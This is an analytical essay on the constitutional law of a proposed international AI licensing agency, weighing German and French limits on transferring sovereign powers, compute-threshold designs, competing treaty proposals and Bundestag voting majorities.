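A licensing system works only if a refusal stops the training run, whereas inspectors can report a violation and leave the response to national officials. The example agency's refusals bind companies directly, and its technical board can change who needs a licence. No court has ruled on such powers over AI, so predictions about them rely on rulings about other bodies.

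### The agency's powers under review

| Power | Limit most likely to apply | How strong the objection is |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Parliament must be able to foresee what it is accepting | Weak, especially if members may deviate openly |
| Licences that bind companies | Equivalent protection of fundamental rights | Strong without an independent tribunal, moderate with one |
| Lowering the threshold | No body may extend its own powers | Strong if the treaty sets no lower limit, fairly weak within a fixed range |
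| Contributions | Budget autonomy | Very weak at the level of ordinary membership fees |

A standard on protecting AI models against theft binds no company in Germany until a German statute or authority adopts it. An ordinary approval act is therefore enough for Germany to join a treaty that obliges members to adopt such standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires even less of its members. Jianyun Huang explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that a state need only notify the organisation if it deviates from an ICAO standard, and that almost every state has adopted the standards because deviations are visible. A right to deviate would also help in France, where the Constitutional Council objects if other members can outvote France in a field inherent to sovereignty. But standards with such a right would not restrain a developer whose government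 wants it to be ahead.

Binding licences clearly transfer sovereign powers, because if the agency refuses a licence to a company in Munich, the company must obey the decision as it stands. The company could challenge a German authority's refusal in an administrative court, so the treaty has to offer a comparable remedy. The independence of the agency's board also needs a specific justification, which could be the need to protect it from pressure by developers. France might have to amend its constitution before joining, because the military uses of advanced AI could make it a field inherent to sovereignty.

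The power to lower the threshold is the hardest to defend, although the board would have a good reason to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years and 10^24 in a little over four. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

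The threshold also determines whom the agency governs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected international rules for the most advanced models to concern five to ten very large companies. Four tenfold cuts would lower the example agency's threshold to 10^22 operations. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many operations in about a week. At that threshold, the agency would be licensing small firms and university departments.

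Under the Eurocontrol rule, parliament must approve essential changes to an organisation's work, but not every technical addition. A modest cut might count as technical, but a ten-thousandfold cut would not. A German court could object even before the board had made any cut, because parliament could not have known when it approved the treaty how far the power would reach.

The contributions should cause little difficulty as long as members pay them from their own budgets. A fee that the agency charged developers directly would be a transfer of sovereign powers, like Eurocontrol's charges to airlines.

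### Whom the agency binds

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies. In constitutional terms, the main difference between such proposals is whether the body's decisions bind states or companies.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies states by checking whether they have adopted the international standards and can enforce them. National regulators would license frontier models above a limit such as 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Other members would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. The organisation would monitor companies directly only for states that asked it to. Trager and colleagues note that their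 system needs no special treaty powers, because it depends on each member's domestic law.

Germany could join such a system without transferring sovereign powers to the organisation. However, the EU controls its members' trade policy, so the EU would have to impose the import ban. The constitutional burden would be light, but companies would have less legal protection than this suggests. If Germany lost its certificate, a careful developer in Munich could lose its foreign markets because of the German regulator's failings. The organisation would not have made any decision about the developer for the developer to appeal against.

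Belfield gives national regulators a similar role, which could in time include approving each large training run in advance. An international agency would harmonise and monitor their rules, and only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, describes a possible national regulator. Developers would need a licence for training runs of 10^25 operations or more, and a safety board would set the thresholds and could order a model's shutdown. In Germany, a national board with these powers would still raise constitutional questions, but the Bundestag could correct its mandate by amending a statute, without needing other states to agree.

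Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a much stronger central body. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body can change the thresholds and order a pause in training. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, supervises it, and either country can veto its decisions.

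The draft addresses its bans to states, but a developer in Munich would still need permission from representatives of two foreign governments. Article 24(1) of the Basic Law does not permit transfers of sovereign powers to foreign states. German judges could perhaps treat the inspectors as organs of the new coalition, as they treated the American President as an organ of NATO in the missile case, but the draft makes this difficult by describing the inspectors as representatives of their own countries. Germany would have no vote on the thresholds unless it joined the Council. But only Council members pay for the regular budget, so the draft would hardly affect the Bundestag's budget autonomy.

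MIRI's design is stricter because it is meant to prevent AI far more capable than humans, which Scher and colleagues believe could cause human extinction. They do not think national regulation would be enough. In a related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

| Design | Who decides on a training run in Germany | Transfer of sovereign powers? | Main weakness |
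|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A German regulator | Probably not | Depends on other states' willingness to restrict trade |
| Belfield | A German regulator | Probably not | Depends on control of the chip supply |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes, and possibly to the wrong kind of recipient | Germany has no vote |
| The example agency | The agency | Yes | The board can extend its own reach |

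Most proposals reported since the leaders' call of September 2026 give no role to a central licensing body. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column from shortly after the call, recommends binding national law for AI laboratories, internationally agreed thresholds for testing, and international verification only for the most capable systems. It also reports that the US representative at the UN Security Council rejected any centralised international control of AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and the EU's members require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a paper by the legal scholar Federico Fusco, published on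 16 November, that favours confidential notification to a regulator over licensing. National or EU law could impose all of these duties, so the proposals largely avoid the constitutional problems of a central licence. They also give no international body the power to stop a dangerous training run when the responsible government refuses to act.

### Drafting choices and their costs

A treaty can keep the licensing system and reduce the constitutional risk by addressing the agency's decisions to states rather than companies. If the agency refused a licence, Germany would have to refuse it under German law, and the company could challenge that refusal in a German court. Germany would probably not be transferring sovereign powers, because only the German decision would bind the company. The missile ruling leaves some doubt, since Germany could no longer permit the training run on its own.

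Enforcement would then depend on each government. The cluster of 30,000 chips described in the background section needs just over three months to complete 10^26 operations. If a national authority took four weeks to carry out an order to stop, the developer could complete almost 30 per cent of the run in that time. With a threshold of 10^25, the cluster could reach the limit in ten days. National statutes can reduce this problem by banning every run above the threshold until the developer has a licence, so that any delay by the authority postpones the run. But courts in different countries could still reach different results, and a later German statute might override the treaty. Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond quickly to violations, which is plausible only where the government wants to stop them.

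A **closed list of powers** shows parliament what it is transferring and prevents the agency from giving itself new tasks. It also makes the agency slow to adapt. Scher and colleagues warn that future methods may need far less computing power, and an agency that can license only large training runs would have no authority over them. Huang, in a post on Völkerrechtsblog, suggests a framework treaty followed by separate protocols, so that states can add obligations as they agree on them. In Germany, each protocol that transferred new powers would need its own approval act, which voters could try to challenge.

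The treaty could let the board move the threshold within a fixed range, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and require national parliaments to approve any change beyond it. Parliament would know from the lower limit how many developers the agency could reach. The upper limit would prevent a board under industry pressure from raising the threshold so far that hardly anyone needed a licence.

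If the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the board would reach the floor in a little over two years. Parliaments would then have to agree on the next cut. If 20 parliaments each had an independent 95 per cent chance of approving it in time, the chance that all 20 would do so is only about 36 per cent. Applying the cut only in countries that had approved it would avoid this deadlock, but developers could then move their training runs to the other members.

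A schedule in the treaty might work better. Members could agree from the start that the threshold would fall threefold each year until it reached 10^24, unless they voted to stop it. Parliament would know the whole path when it approved the treaty, and no board would extend its own powers. However, progress may not follow the schedule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reduced the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

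**Recorded reasons** help courts check that the board has weighed the effects of its decisions, but they can reveal technical secrets. Trager and colleagues give the example of a discovery that makes training ten times more efficient. A regulator that learned of it might reasonably lower the threshold, but competitors and hostile governments would learn from a public explanation that such a discovery existed. The board would have to give the full reasons to the tribunal and national parliaments in confidence and publish only a summary, though even the timing of the change might reveal something.

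An **independent tribunal** is the main answer to the objection about fundamental rights. It needs an urgent procedure, because a developer that has reserved thousands of chips loses money every day it waits. A deadline of perhaps four weeks for the final decision would be safer than letting the tribunal permit a training run during an appeal, since the developer might finish the model before the judges decided that it was too dangerous to train. The tribunal would need judges or advisers who understood the technology well enough to work at that speed.

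**Capped contributions** are a simple precaution against a dispute over the budget. But the agency's workload would grow whenever the board lowered the threshold, and its income might not grow with it. Licence fees would help, but the agency could charge companies directly only if members had also transferred that power to it.

A **right to withdraw** makes the treaty easier to defend in France, where the Constitutional Council objects to irrevocable commitments in fields inherent to sovereignty. In Germany, it answers part of the concern that parliament cannot take back a transferred power. But it also makes it easier for a government to leave just when the agency is about to stop its leading developer. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice, and built nuclear weapons. The example cluster needs about three months to reach 10^26 operations.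 Trager and colleagues also warn that if one important market left their stronger version, in which members must restrict trade with uncertified countries, a series of other members could follow. A one-year notice period would give other members time to respond and would probably still satisfy the French test, because the commitment would not be irrevocable.

For urgent cases, the treaty could allow an **emergency stop that lapses unless members confirm it**. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The example agency could use the same period and require the governments to confirm the stop, with the German representative acting on the Bundestag's instructions. Thirty days should be enough, since the Bundestag assessed the European Central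 Bank's documents in six days in 2020.

The voting rule is harder to choose. If confirmation required consensus, one government could end the stop by withholding its consent. If a majority were enough, the others could outvote Germany, so the treaty would have to define the grounds for a stop more precisely. The treaty should also bar the agency from issuing a new stop on the same grounds, since a series of 30-day orders could otherwise replace the formal procedure for lowering the threshold.

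### The votes in Berlin

The Bundestag elected in February 2025 has 630 seats, so a two-thirds majority requires 420 votes. The governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), fall well short of that on their own and would still fall narrowly short with the Greens' support.

| Parties voting for the treaty | Seats | More than half (316) | Two-thirds (420) |
|---|---|---|---|
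| CDU/CSU (208) and SPD (120) | 328 | Yes | No |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens (85) | 413 | Yes | No, seven short |
| CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens and Left (64) | 477 | Yes | Yes |
| CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD (152) | 480 | Yes | Yes |

The requirement refers to all members of the Bundestag, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A treaty that needs two-thirds therefore needs at least seven votes from the Left, the AfD or other members outside the three groups. The CDU has ruled out cooperation with both parties since 2018. The Bundesrat would also have to approve by two-thirds, or 46 of its 69 votes. Each Land casts its votes as a block, and a Land government whose coalition partners disagree usually abstains, which counts as a vote against.

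If an ordinary statute is enough, the two governing parties can pass it in the Bundestag without the opposition. They need a majority of the votes cast, and they hold 328 of the 630 seats. The Bundesrat can only object unless the act's content requires its consent, and 316 members of the Bundestag can normally override an objection.

The uncertainty would be greatest if the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens all voted for the treaty. Their 413 votes would satisfy Article 24(1) but fall short of the two-thirds majority that Article 23 requires, and a single voter could ask the Federal Constitutional Court to decide which article applied.

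The negotiators can make Article 24(1) more likely to apply by keeping the agency's ties to the EU loose, but they would then lose some of the EU's help with enforcement. If the agency addressed its decisions to states, an ordinary statute would be even more likely to be enough, because the states might not be transferring any sovereign powers.

### Rare refusals and long delays

A sceptic could argue that this drafting matters little, because courts almost never keep a country out of a treaty if its government has the votes it needs. The German court let the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties, the euro rescue fund and the EU's recovery borrowing go ahead. It annulled the first act approving the patent court agreement because too few members of parliament had voted for it, but parliament then passed another. France usually amends its constitution when the Constitutional Council finds a conflict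 with a treaty.

The record supports the sceptic on the outcome but not on the timing. The first patent complaint stopped German ratification for almost three years, and the Lisbon case took more than a year. In the rescue-fund case, Germany ratified within about three months of parliament's vote, and the court lifted its ban on signing the recovery-fund act after three weeks. The judges can therefore act quickly when they see an emergency, but a government cannot rely on them to do so.

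A three-year delay could seriously weaken a limit on AI training. If the operations needed to train a given model fell threefold each year, a run just below 10^26 operations would by then produce a model that would have needed 27 times as many when the governments signed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a related problem for rival powers that pause frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, and the others have less time to respond. In one numerical example, cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months. Gan's model does not cover ratification, but it suggests that if an important state joined late, the agreement could start with a shorter response window.

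Courts would probably cause only part of the delay. According to The Indian Express, United Nations experts first met in 2004 to discuss rules for cyberspace and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. Negotiations on a binding AI agency could easily take longer than a case before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also doubt that an international body could keep its standards up to date once it existed.

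Litigation is still one of the easier delays to limit in advance. The government can seek the larger majority where it is available, and the negotiators can include a tribunal and a minimum threshold. They can also avoid making the treaty depend on one country. The patent agreement could not enter into force without Germany, so one complaint delayed the court for every member. If any 15 ratifications were enough to start the AI agency, a German case would delay only Germany's membership. National or EU rules would have to cover developers in Germany until the case ended, because the agency would have no authority over them.
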